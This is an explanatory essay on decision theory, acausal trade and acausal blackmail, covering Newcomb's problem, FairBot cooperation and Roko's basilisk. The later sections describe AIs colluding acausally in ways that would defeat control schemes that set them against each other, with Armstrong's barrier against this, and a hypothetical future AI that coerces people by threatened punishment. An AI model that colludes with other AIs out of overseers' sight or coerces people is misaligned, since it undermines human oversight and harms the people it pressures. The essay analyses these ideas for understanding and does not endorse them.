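# Acausal Trade, Acausal Blackmail and Ideas That Are Dangerous Only If Correct

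## Choosing when someone can predict your choice

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate or otherwise affect each other but can reason about what the other will do. Each agent does what the other wants because it expects the other to reciprocate only if it does. Acausal blackmail applies the same reasoning to a threat, which works only because its target predicts it. "Acausal" means that the two agents' choices are linked even though neither choice affects the other.

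The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, an argument that a user called Roko posted in 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. According to the argument, a future AI would punish people who foresaw it and did not help to create it, so just hearing the argument puts a person at risk. People often cite it as an idea that would be harmful only if it were correct.

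Whether the idea is correct depends a good deal on decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. Acausal trade and acausal blackmail both require that an agent can have good reason to act on a link based on prediction rather than cause and effect. Philosophers were arguing about this decades before Roko's post, mostly using invented cases about boxes of money and prisoners.

### Expected utility, and two ways to read it

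The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent does the act. The standard advice in decision theory is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

The word "if" causes trouble because "the probability of X if I do A" can mean either how likely X is given the news that I did A, or how likely my doing A would make X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. After one toss lands heads, heads on the next toss is more probable than before, because the first result is evidence about the bias, but the first toss has no effect on the second.

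Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act using the probability of each outcome given that you do it, so you should choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had done. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what an act causes, so you should choose the act with the best expected effects. The two theories usually lead to the same choice. Studying for an exam, for example, is a sign that you will pass because it helps you pass. The theories lead to different choices when an act is a sign of something good that it does nothing to cause, and such cases are easy to construct with a reliable predictor.

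### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. There are two boxes, and you can take both or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque, and a predictor, meaning an agent that forecasts your choice and acts on the forecast, has already set its contents. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. You know all this, including that the predictor is usually right.

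| | Predictor expected one box (B is full) | Predictor expected both (B is empty) |
|---|---|---|
| You take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that dollars measure utility and that the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice you make. For a follower of EDT, taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000, since a person who takes both finds the million only when the predictor is wrong. The two values are equal at p = 0.5005, and *The Expected Value Approach to Newcomb's Problem* gives the same threshold. Above it, EDT favours taking only box B. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses an accuracy of 99%, at which taking only box B is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000.

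The threshold is this low only because the million is so much larger than the thousand. EDT favours taking one box when the predictor's accuracy is above one half plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one. If box A held $500,000, the accuracy would have to be above 75%.

A follower of CDT calculates differently. Let q be the probability that box B is already full. Your choice can't change what is in the box, so q is the same whichever option you consider. Taking only box B is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of q. The predictor's accuracy, p, doesn't appear in the calculation, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes at any accuracy, including 100%.

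One can see the same thing in the table without any probabilities: in each column, the lower figure beats the upper one by $1,000. Decision theorists say that taking both boxes *dominates* taking one. People who take one box nonetheless tend to walk away with a million dollars and people who take both tend to walk away with a thousand. (Defenders of CDT know this, and reply that the predictor has set things up to reward irrational people.)

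### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Newcomb's predictor is unusual, but the same structure appears between two ordinary players. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people in separate rooms each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 10 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 15 and the cooperator gets 0.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
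|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 10 for you, 10 for the other | 0 for you, 15 for the other |
| You defect | 15 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

The other player could instead be an exact copy of you. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes this case with two identical deterministic agents, each of which knows that the other is identical. They can't communicate between their rooms, so neither agent's choice affects the other's, but both make the same choice.

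An agent following CDT assigns some probability q to the copy cooperating, and holds q fixed while comparing its own options because its choice has no effect on the copy. Cooperating is worth 10q, and defecting is worth 15q + 1 × (1 − q), or 14q + 1. Defecting is better by 4q + 1, which is at least one point whatever q is, so the agent defects. Its copy reasons the same way, and each of them gets 1 point.

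For an agent following EDT, cooperating would be conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates, and defecting would be conclusive evidence that the copy defects. The agent is therefore choosing between 10 points and 1 point, so it cooperates. An agent following one of the logical decision theories (discussed below) also gets 10, but it cooperates because it sees both choices as a single decision that takes effect in two rooms. It asks what conclusion its reasoning should reach, and if the conclusion is "cooperate", both cooperate. The cells with 15 and 0 in them describe situations that cannot occur, and Soares and Fallenstein criticize CDT for giving them weight in its expected-utility calculation.

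Each agent in this story cares only about its own points. It cooperates with its copy because that gets it 10 points instead of 1.

The copy doesn't have to be exact either. If the other player makes the same choice as you with probability r, then under EDT cooperating is worth 10r and defecting is worth 15 − 14r, so cooperating is better when r is above 62.5%. Soares and Fallenstein mention an opponent who matches you 90% of the time. With these payoffs, cooperating with that opponent is worth 9 points and defecting is worth 2.4.

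Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. The payoffs Yudkowsky and Soares use make this easy to see. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect; a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. This is the payoff table for Newcomb's problem, with "the other player cooperates" in place of "box B is full". Lewis also pointed out that the disagreement over what to choose arises even if the prediction is quite poor. Some philosophers reject the identity, arguing that the people in the two problems don't know the same things. Badici (2023) examines this objection in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*. Even if the comparison is a little loose, it is useful because it suggests treating a good prediction of you as something like a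 copy of you in the predictor's mind.

### Logical decision theories

Logical decision theories start from that suggestion. Someone who follows one of them treats a choice as fixing the output of a decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, on the wiki Arbital, summarizes the shared principle as "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm."

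Yudkowsky and Soares explain the link with two unconnected calculators on opposite sides of the globe, possibly of different designs, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, because both are computing the same function. In the same way, the predictor's model of you and your own deliberation both compute the same thing. They call this relation subjunctive dependence and distinguish it from mere correlation, such as both calculators happening to be pink. If someone had bought one in green, the other would still have been pink.

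The distinction separates these theories from EDT, which so far has given the same answers. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a certain lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. EDT is usually said to recommend giving up smoking, since learning that one smokes would be bad news about the lesion, though some of its defenders deny this. Followers of CDT and functional decision theory both smoke, since deciding differently would not change who has the lesion. The functional decision theorist still takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor, unlike the lesion, is running a model of the decision.

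Three theories in this family matter for what follows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed timeless decision theory. He sketched it on the forum in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) and set it out at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, described what became updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program. The physical universe is a larger program that calls yours in various places, possibly many, and may also contain other programs that always give the same output as yours. You decide by picking the output that makes the larger program run the way you would like. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented functional decision theory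 (FDT) in 2017 as a single rule for philosophers to weigh against CDT and EDT.

All three require the agent to consider what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output it does not actually give. This is a logical counterfactual, like asking what would be the case if 6288 + 1048 were 7000. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no one has a satisfactory account of how to reason about logical counterfactuals, and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. CDT remains the standard view among academic decision theorists, and philosophers dispute the alternatives, for example in the critique *On Functional Decision Theory*.

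### Policies and commitments

A policy is a rule for what an agent will do in each situation it might face. Choosing a policy can give different results from choosing a single act. The standard example is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you will pay her $1,000 when you arrive. She can't make you pay, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether you are lying when you promise to. Dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000.

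If you judge each act separately, paying the driver once you are safe in the city costs $1,000 and gets you nothing. A follower of CDT therefore doesn't pay. Neither does a follower of EDT, who already knows about the rescue and would learn from paying only that they are $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will most likely leave them there.

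If the driver misjudges honest and dishonest people equally often, a policy of paying loses you $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and your life in the other, for an expected loss of $10,990. With a policy of not paying, you die in 99 cases out of 100 and ride for free in the other, for an expected loss of $990,000. Someone who chooses between policies will therefore choose to pay, and will follow through in the city even though paying no longer gains them anything.

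Dai's post works through a harsher case, the counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced on LessWrong a few months before. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you money. Yet with a near-perfect predictor, a policy of paying is worth about $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 less half of $100), and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that chooses its policy as if it had not yet seen the coin pays the $100. Such an agent is called "updateless" because it does not update on what it has seen.

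The logical decision theories differ on whether an agent should choose individual acts or an overall policy. Timeless decision theory chooses an act given what the agent has observed. Dai's first post did not have the agent work out the best overall policy, as a discussion in *UDT1.01* notes; Dai added that in a follow-up. Yudkowsky and Soares state FDT in terms of acts for simplicity, but say in a footnote that they prefer the version that chooses policies. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate updatelessness from logical dependence. An updateless version of CDT would take one box in Newcomb's problem even with both boxes transparent, a case that Yudkowsky and Soares regard as equivalent to the hitchhiker's. To cooperate with a copy, an agent also needs logical dependence.

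An agent can get some of the benefit of choosing policies without giving up CDT, by making a commitment: binding itself to a policy so that it follows the policy even when doing so no longer pays. Someone who follows CDT and hears about Newcomb's problem a week before the predictor arrives has every reason to bind herself to taking one box, because doing so causes the predictor to fill it. Similarly, an agent that is about to be copied and set against its copy will, if it follows CDT, bind itself to cooperate and get 10 points where it would have got 1. (Commitment is also available to a threatener, who may bind itself to punish, and to a target, who may bind itself not to pay.)

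CDT does not support making the commitment late. Soares and Fallenstein consider the same agent, with the same preferences, when its chance to commit comes just after the copying. It now regards the copy's behaviour as beyond its control, so it expects that committing to cooperate would only lose it points, and it declines. Yudkowsky and Soares count it in favour of FDT that its followers act as they would have committed to act, without needing a chance to commit beforehand.

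## How acausal trade is supposed to work

In the cases so far, someone tells the agent that it faces either a predictor with a good record or an exact copy of itself in another room. An acausal trader has to work out for itself what it is facing. It may have no evidence that its partner exists, and the partner may want quite different things. The idea grew out of a puzzle about twenty people and a billion dollars, in which the players had nearly everything in common. Later writers argued that agents with much less in common could also trade.

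### Superrationality

In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter reprinted a June 1983 magazine column that introduced this puzzle. An oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, including you. If exactly one person replies by telegram within 48 hours, that person gets a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. You don't know who the others are, and the trillionaire will cancel the offer if anyone tries to find out. The winner is not allowed to share the money.

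Suppose you conclude that a rational person would reply. The other nineteen are just as rational and have the same letter, so they conclude the same, and twenty worthless telegrams arrive. If you conclude that a rational person would hold back, no telegrams arrive. Hofstadter's solution is for each player to reply at random with the same probability, s. The chance that exactly one player replies is then 20 × s × (1 − s)¹⁹, which is highest when s is 1/20. So each player rolls a twenty-sided die and replies only if it lands on 20. Somebody wins about 38% of the time, and each player's own chance is just under 2%. That is low, but if all twenty follow the same rule, any rule without randomness gives them no chance.

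Hofstadter called players of this kind superrational. They are rational, count on one another to be rational, count on one another to count on it, and so on, and they take this into account when they choose. He compared them to two schoolchildren in distant counties who both divide 507 by 13, much as Yudkowsky and Soares later used their two calculators. A child who first gets 49 and then corrects it to 39 changes her mind about what the other child wrote, without imagining that the other child's answer changed at that moment.

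He also tested the idea by asking twenty friends to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's single answer would count against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. If all twenty cooperated, each would get $57, and if all defected, $19. Hofstadter expected most of them to cooperate. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, and six cooperated and got $15 each. Some of the six had reasons unrelated to superrationality. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want to go down in an international journal as a defector. Hofstadter's letter had assured the players that they were all about equally bright, but evidently this did not make them reason alike or expect that they would.

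### Acting for what you cannot cause

The philosopher John Leslie (1991) applied similar reasoning to places that can never affect each other. He imagined a universe in two halves, with himself in one and his exact double in the other. If he throws a stone, his double throws one too, so if he wants a bird killed in the other half, he only has to throw a stone the right way in his own. Leslie called this "quasi-causing".

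Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, made such reasoning part of a larger case that genuine choice is possible in a mechanical, even deterministic, universe. He summarized the argument in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. If the universe is deterministic, its state a billion years ago either did or did not lead to Drescher raising his right hand now. If he wants it to have been a state that did, he only has to raise his hand. Doing so doesn't change or cause anything in the past, but Drescher argues that he has exactly as much choice about whether the past state led to this as he has about raising his hand. It can therefore make sense to act for the sake of something that your act cannot cause.

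He then applies this to a prisoner's dilemma between players who need not be copies of each other. If both solve the problem correctly, each can expect the other to reach the same answer, so both cooperate.

Drescher also argued that the person you help can be different from the person whose help you want. Your decision whether to help one stranger may correspond to another stranger's decision whether to help you. This can hold even if the other stranger never learns what you did and, Drescher thinks, even if they have already helped you. He noted that this resembles the Golden Rule, although the motive is still self-interest.

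Drescher acknowledged that the argument assumes perfectly rational players who know this about each other, and that he knew of no satisfactory treatment of people with ordinary rationality. He also acknowledged that the argument needs but lacks a theory of what would be true if one acted differently. Yudkowsky and Soares later conceded much the same gap in FDT.

### Trading with a stranger

Hofstadter's players are practically interchangeable, and Drescher's are at least solving the same problem. *Acausal Trade*, a wiki entry that Joshua Fox began in 2012 and others have since edited, drops the requirement that the agents be alike. They can have different designs and goals, and neither has to know that the other exists. They may be so far apart that light can't pass between them, or one may live in the other's future. Each relies only on the other's ability to predict it, not on reputation,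 retaliation or a court to keep the other honest.

The reasoning has four steps.

1. The agent infers that a partner may exist. People can guess that there are other people with minds and circumstances like their own. A superintelligent AI could reason that intelligence is useful for almost any goal, so other very intelligent agents have probably arisen elsewhere.
2. It infers what the partner wants. This is hard, because goals can be complicated and arbitrary, and Fox concedes that an agent may be unable to identify any specific partner with a meaningful chance of existing. In that case it can spread its effort over many possible partners and do more for the likelier ones.
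3. It infers that the partner's choice depends on its own. The partner has to be good at predicting the agent, and has to be disposed to help only if it predicts help in return. The agent has to be able to work out that the partner is like this.
4. It acts, by producing some of what the partner wants at some cost to its own goals. If the partner exists and has reasoned the same way, it does likewise. Neither of them need ever find out whether the trade took place.

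Both agents have to be clever enough to follow this reasoning. The weaker one also has to be able to do something the stronger one values.

In Fox's example, one agent values time and another values space, and each may be in an environment rich in either resource. When the agent that values time is in a space-rich environment, it can do little for itself, but it could do a lot for the other agent, for instance by running that agent's program there.

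Fox gives no figures, but suppose each agent is equally likely to land in either kind of environment. An agent can produce 10 units of what it values in the environment that suits it. In the other, it can produce either 1 unit for itself or 10 for its partner. If both agents work only for themselves, each gets 10 units half the time and 1 unit half the time, or 5.5 on average. If each works for its partner whenever it is in the wrong environment, each gets 10 on average, 5 from its own work and 5 from its partner's.

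This assumes that there are two environments, so that the agent that values time but has plenty of space can hope its partner has plenty of time. If there is only one environment, and it turns out to be rich in space, nobody will help that agent in return. It would still help if it chose its policy as though it didn't yet know whether its environment would be rich in space or time, just as an updateless agent pays the $100 in the counterfactual mugging. Fox's account allows for this because it treats acausal trade as a special case of updateless decision theory. But Stuart Armstrong's *Acausal Trade: Introduction* (2017) deliberately leaves out deals made "before existence". In his model, an agent has no obligation to serve the goals it might have had if things had gone differently.

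### When a trade pays

Let c be what helping costs you, g what the partner's help is worth to you, and p the probability that the partner exists. If it does exist, it helps with probability x if you help and with probability y if you don't. Helping is then worth p × x × g − c to you, and not helping is worth p × y × g. Write d for x − y, the amount by which your helping raises the partner's chance of helping. Then helping is better whenever

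p × d × g > c.

Suppose c = 1, g = 10 and p = 0.5. If d is 0.4, helping brings you an expected 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2 units in return for giving up 1, so the trade is worthwhile. If d is 0.1, helping brings you an expected half a unit, so the trade isn't worthwhile. The break-even point is d = 0.2. If your partner makes the same choice as you 70% of the time, whichever choice you make, d is 0.4, because it helps 70% of the time if you help and 30% if you don't. If it matches you 55% of the time, d is 0.1.

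The partner's generosity doesn't enter into it. If a partner is certain to help whatever you do, d is zero and you gain nothing by helping, just as with a partner that is certain not to. A follower of CDT sets d to zero for every partner it can't affect, and so never trades. For a follower of EDT, d is how much your helping counts as evidence that the partner helps. In the logical decision theories, it is how far the partner's choice depends on the output of your decision procedure. (Threats rely on a similar quantity, with harm in place of help.)

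The partner has to do the same calculation, using its own estimate of the chance that you exist. Armstrong models this situation by putting each agent in a separate room, where it exists with some probability and can give up part of what it wants in order to produce what an agent in another room wants. The agents never interact and may not know how many rooms there are.

Armstrong opens by admitting that he has never really understood acausal trade, and he simplifies a lot. He leaves out infinite universes, where it isn't clear how to compare outcomes. He also assumes that a fair deal gives both partners the same benefit. Real partners would have to settle on the same division of the gains without talking to each other, and the condition above doesn't help with that because it takes c and g as given.

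### Where the link could come from

One possible source of d is simulation. Newcomb's predictor, for example, could run a model of you and watch what it does. Drescher points out that the simulator has to avoid simulating itself, and this is a serious problem when two agents want to trade. If A simulates B in full, it has to simulate B simulating A, who is simulating B, and so on without end. One of them could stop early and guess. Alternatively, only one of them could simulate, but then the other needs another way to predict what its partner will do.

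Agents can use proofs to avoid the regress. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies prisoner's dilemmas between programs that can read each other's source code. The simplest kind of cooperative program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code makes the two defect against each other. A more flexible program, FairBot, searches all proofs up to a certain length for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

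When two FairBots play each other, both cooperate if they can search long enough proofs. One would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect, because each program's choice seems to depend on the other's. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first.

The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose a proof system can prove that a particular statement is true if it has a proof. By the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". From the code alone, one can prove that if this statement has a short enough proof, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof.

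The theorem's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians know how to construct. Let L be the sentence "If L has a proof, both FairBots cooperate."

1. Suppose L has a proof. The proof system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Combining this with L gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Each FairBot finds that proof, and so cooperates.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if L has a proof, both FairBots cooperate. But that is just what L states, so they amount to a proof of L.
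4. L therefore has a proof, and by steps 1 and 2 both FairBots cooperate.

Logicians already had a version of this for idealized agents that can search proofs of any length. No real computer can do that, so Critch showed that the proofs in these steps fit within a length limit once the limit is high enough. They fit because the extra length they need grows roughly with the number of digits in the limit, far more slowly than the limit itself. He also proved that, under some technical conditions, any two programs that cooperate upon finding a proof of the other's cooperation will cooperate with each other, even if the programs are different, provided both search far enough. Nobody can exploit FairBot, because there is no proof that an opponent will cooperate if it is going to defect.

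For acausal trade, the main value of this result is that it shows "I'll help if you'll help" need not go round in circles. But the FairBots start with each other's source code, and an agent that has never had any contact with its partner has no code to read. It would have to guess what sort of program the partner is and prove things about the guess. (FairBot is also not much of a bargainer. It cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everybody, where defecting would get it 3 points instead of 2.)

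The remaining source, similarity of reasoning, requires neither simulations nor source code. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) adapts Hofstadter's experiment into a donation game. Each of twenty players can give $2 to every other player or take $5. If everyone gives, each gets $38, and if everyone takes, each gets $5. The organizer tells the players that they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one. If your giving makes each other player more likely to give by d, then giving earns you an expected 38 × d dollars and costs you $5, so it pays once d is above about 13 percentage points.

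Oesterheld then argues that the universe is probably large enough to contain many agents who think about such choices much as we do, though we can never reach most of them. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and your part of the universe has little left. You could do 1 more unit of good by your own values, or 100 units by the values of distant agents who care about other things, such as art. Somewhere else, an art lover has plenty of art and is surrounded by suffering that she could easily relieve. If she reasons as you do, your choosing to help makes it more likely that she helps. You give up 1 unit and could gain 100, so the trade is worthwhile if p × d is above 1%. Oesterheld agrees with Drescher that the agents you help don't have to be the ones who can help you.

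The link through similarity is easy to break. In one of Oesterheld's examples, you are on your way to post your answer in the donation game when a postal worker tells you, with a superb record of such predictions, that 18 of the other 19 players will take the money. Your own choice now tells you almost nothing new about theirs. For someone who judges individual acts, d falls to roughly zero and the reason to give disappears. If the postal worker tells all the players this sort of thing, they all take the money and do worse than if they had heard nothing. (An agent that had committed to giving beforehand, or that chooses policies updatelessly, could still give.)

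Oesterheld says that people on Earth usually know too much about one another, and reason too differently, for the argument to have much force between them, so he applies it to distant parts of the universe. But the ignorance that keeps d high also makes it harder to know what a partner would want. He thinks biological and cultural evolution provide at least weak evidence about that. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published the paper, lists further work on the idea up to 2025 in its *Overview*, but says the idea isn't a current research priority.

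Similarity can also undermine cooperation. Hofstadter describes a game, suggested by the mathematician Bob Wolf, in which each of twenty people can push a button and get $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back pays more on average as long as each of the others has less than about an 11% chance of pushing. But a player who notices herself wavering has reason to think the others are wavering too. That makes pushing more tempting, and she can assume the others have noticed this as well. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt", and thought that clever players might be more prone to it than slow ones.

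### Backing out at the last moment

Fox argues that you can't gain by backing out after your partner has predicted that you will help, if your partner is a good enough predictor. Such a partner would have foreseen that you would back out, even if you first meant to help, and so would not help you.

Hofstadter faced a similar objection about the billion-dollar game, that if your die comes up wrong, you can win only by sending a telegram anyway. He replied that if you send one, you never really decided to abide by the die, because your decision shows in what you do, not in what you said beforehand.

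Critch gives a more exact version. Two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms, and each is about to print its answer. The first has already found a proof that the second will cooperate, so it will cooperate too, and nothing the second prints can change that. If only cause and effect matter, the second should print "defect" and get 3 points instead of 2. But what it prints follows from its code. A program whose code led it to defect here would have been a different program, and the first FairBot would not have found a proof that it would cooperate. Since a FairBot cooperates only when it finds such a proof, no program can defect against a FairBot that cooperates with it.

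This answers the objection for traders who predict each other well. If your partner can't distinguish a reliable helper from someone who will back out, d is close to zero and you lose nothing by backing out. Rough predictability isn't enough, and whether a human could be predictable enough to a future AI is a separate question.

### Partners who never meet

Another objection is that nobody cares about beings they can never meet. Fox answers that people care about strangers in distant countries, about the suffering of people who died long ago, and even about fictional characters. These examples show that people have such feelings, but not that they would give up much because of them.

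A better answer is that a trader only has to care about something its partner can bring about, wherever the partner is, and not about the partner itself. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, anywhere, benefits if someone makes paperclips in a galaxy it will never see. An agent that wants only a large bank balance here gets nothing from those paperclips, so for that agent g is zero. Oesterheld accepts this limit and lists caring about what happens elsewhere in the multiverse as a precondition for his kind of cooperation. The objection therefore rules out only some traders.

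Armstrong points out that it matters whether the partners will interact later. You can deal with a copy of yourself in the next room once you have both chosen, but never with a copy in another universe. He calls trade between partners who never interact "fully" acausal, and he found a way to prevent it. Some of his proposals for controlling AIs set the AIs against each other, which wouldn't work if they could trade acausally.

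Armstrong's *Acausal Trade Barriers* illustrates acausal trade with two AIs that have no contact. Clippy wants paperclips and Stapley wants staples, but they are otherwise identical. Each can make either 1 of the item it wants or 10 of the item the other wants. Since they reason identically, they both cooperate by making what the other wants, and each gets 10 of the item it wants instead of 1.

Armstrong then changes Clippy's goal to maximizing the number of paperclips minus the number expected if nobody had ever switched Clippy on. He makes the same change to Stapley.

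| | Paperclips | Expected paperclips if nobody had switched Clippy on | Clippy's new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If both are cooperators, Stapley makes its 10 paperclips whether or not anyone switches Clippy on, because it can't find out. Clippy therefore gets no credit for them, only for the 1 paperclip it makes itself, which wouldn't exist otherwise. Both AIs now prefer to defect.

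One commenter objected that the result is unsurprising, since anyone who can rewrite an agent's goals can make it defect. Armstrong replied that he isn't removing the 10 by hand. The subtraction removes whatever an agent gains from acausal trade, without anyone having to know what that gain is, and leaves what the agent achieves directly.

The method doesn't work on partners in adjoining rooms, probably because a partner who meets you later can find out whether anyone switched you on and treat you accordingly. Its help therefore depends on whether you existed. Armstrong noticed a similar gap for an AI that may be living in a simulation, because whoever runs the simulation can see whether anyone switched the AI on inside it. He also said that his method might reduce acausal trade even among agents that nobody has modified, because they would expect fewer potential partners.

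## How blackmail by prediction works, and which decision theories pay

In an acausal trade, each agent helps because it expects help in return. If an agent instead expects harm unless it helps, the same logic seems to give it a reason to comply. LessWrong's *Blackmail / Extortion* defines blackmail as coercing people by threatening to reveal information about them, and extortion as using threats of any kind to get something from people. By these definitions, most acausal blackmail is extortion, since it needn't involve secrets, but it is still usually called blackmail.

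### From a letter to a policy

The decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz describes an ordinary case of blackmail in a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT. Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy has found out and is considering blackmailing him. If he refuses and exposes her, people learn that she is a blackmailer, but they also learn what he did. He would rather pay, and since Stormy can work this out, she has good reason to blackmail him. If she knew he would expose her anyway, she would leave him alone. Schwarz gives this as a standard example of a situation where it would be better to be irrational.

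In her letter, Stormy tells Donald what she wants and what she will do if she doesn't get it. If he knew her well enough to be sure, without a letter, that she would go to the newspapers unless money turned up in her account by Friday, he would have the same reason to pay. The threat is her policy of punishing refusal, and a letter is just one way for him to find out about it.

Without a letter, Stormy also can't bluff. In a letter, she could threaten a punishment she doesn't intend to carry out, but if Donald predicts her correctly, he knows what she would really do. A threat that relies on accurate prediction therefore works only if the threatener would in fact punish a refusal. This is a problem for the threatener, because once the target has refused, carrying out the punishment usually uses up resources and gains the threatener nothing.

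### Alice and Bob

Acausal blackmail requires no contact between the threatener and the target, and the threatener can even live later than the target. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for AI alignment research, illustrates this with two agents, Alice and Bob, in its article on Roko's basilisk. In Roko's version, Bob is a future AI. Nobody has built Bob yet, but Alice knows his exact source code and is certain that he will exist. Bob's code makes him do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Alice knows this from the code, so she seems to have no choice but to leave him the money.

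The outcome depends heavily on which decision theory Bob follows. If he follows CDT, he will neither reward nor punish Alice. By the time he exists, she has either left the money or not, and rewarding or punishing her would use up resources without changing that. Alice can see from his code that he will reason this way, so she keeps her money.

If Bob follows timeless or updateless decision theory, he can have a reason to punish Alice even though he can't affect what she did. Alice predicts him by working through his code, so she has something like a copy of him in her head, and the copy outputs whatever his decision procedure outputs. If that output is "punish", Alice foresees punishment, and this might be what gets her to pay.

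But it is a reason only if foreseeing punishment would get Alice to pay, so Bob also has to predict how she would respond to what she reads in his code. The article assumes that both agents know each other's source code and that each knows the other does.

Alice acts first, and leaving the money causes Bob to treat her well later. So even if she follows CDT, she will pay if she is convinced that Bob would otherwise punish her and the punishment is worse than losing the money. Only the link from Bob's policy to what Alice did before he existed is acausal.

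### When a policy of threatening pays

Let G be what the target's compliance is worth to the threatener, and k what it costs the threatener to punish a refusal. Suppose the target complies with probability a if the threatener has a policy of punishing refusal, and with probability b if it has no such policy. With the policy, the threatener gets G when the target complies and loses k when it refuses, which comes to aG − (1 − a)k on average. Without the policy, it gets bG. So the policy gains the threatener

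(a − b)G − (1 − a)k.

Suppose G = 100, k = 10 and b = 0.1, so one target in ten would do what the threatener wants even without a threat. If the policy raises this to three in ten, the threatener gains 0.2 × 100 − 0.7 × 10 = 13. If the policy makes no difference, so that a is also 0.1, the threatener loses 0.9 × 10 = 9. The threatener breaks even when a = (k + bG)/(k + G), which is a little over 18% here.

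The difference a − b plays the same role here as d did in a trade, where it measured how much your helping raised your partner's chance of helping. But a trader gives something up to help its partner even when everything goes to plan, whereas a threatener gives something up only when the threat fails. If the target is certain to comply, k drops out of the formula, and the threatener gets what it wants without giving anything up.

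If a equals b, G drops out, leaving −(1 − a)k, which is never positive as long as punishing leaves the threatener worse off. The threatener therefore has no reason to threaten a target known to ignore threats, however much it wants the target to comply.

The word "known" is important here. In the example where the policy gains 13, seven targets in ten refuse and the threatener punishes all seven. If it can't distinguish people who ignore threats from people who give in to them, someone who refuses may still suffer for it. (How well refusing works as a policy is a larger question, which comes up again later.)

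### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program that, if run, will publish the information and cost each of them $1,000,000. Once she runs the program, the only way to stop it is for the target to wire her $1,000 within 24 hours. She is a perfect predictor of the target, and she runs the program only if she predicts that the target will pay. The program sends the target a letter explaining all this. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether a target who receives the letter should pay.

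An agent following CDT takes it as given that the program is running. Paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so it pays. An agent following EDT also treats the letter as conclusive evidence that the program is running. It would expect to lose $1,000 on learning that it had paid and $1,000,000 on learning that it had refused, so it pays too. The blackmailer can foresee both decisions, so she can safely blackmail either agent.

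An agent following FDT asks what would follow from each response its decision procedure could give to such a letter. The blackmailer's prediction depends on the same procedure.

- If the output is "pay", she predicts this and runs the program, and the agent loses $1,000.
- If the output is "refuse", she predicts this and doesn't run the program, and the agent loses nothing.

The agent therefore refuses. It would reason this way even while holding the letter, although in the second of these outcomes no letter came. The same reasoning leads the agent to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker after reaching the city. With a perfect predictor, an agent that refuses never receives the letter.

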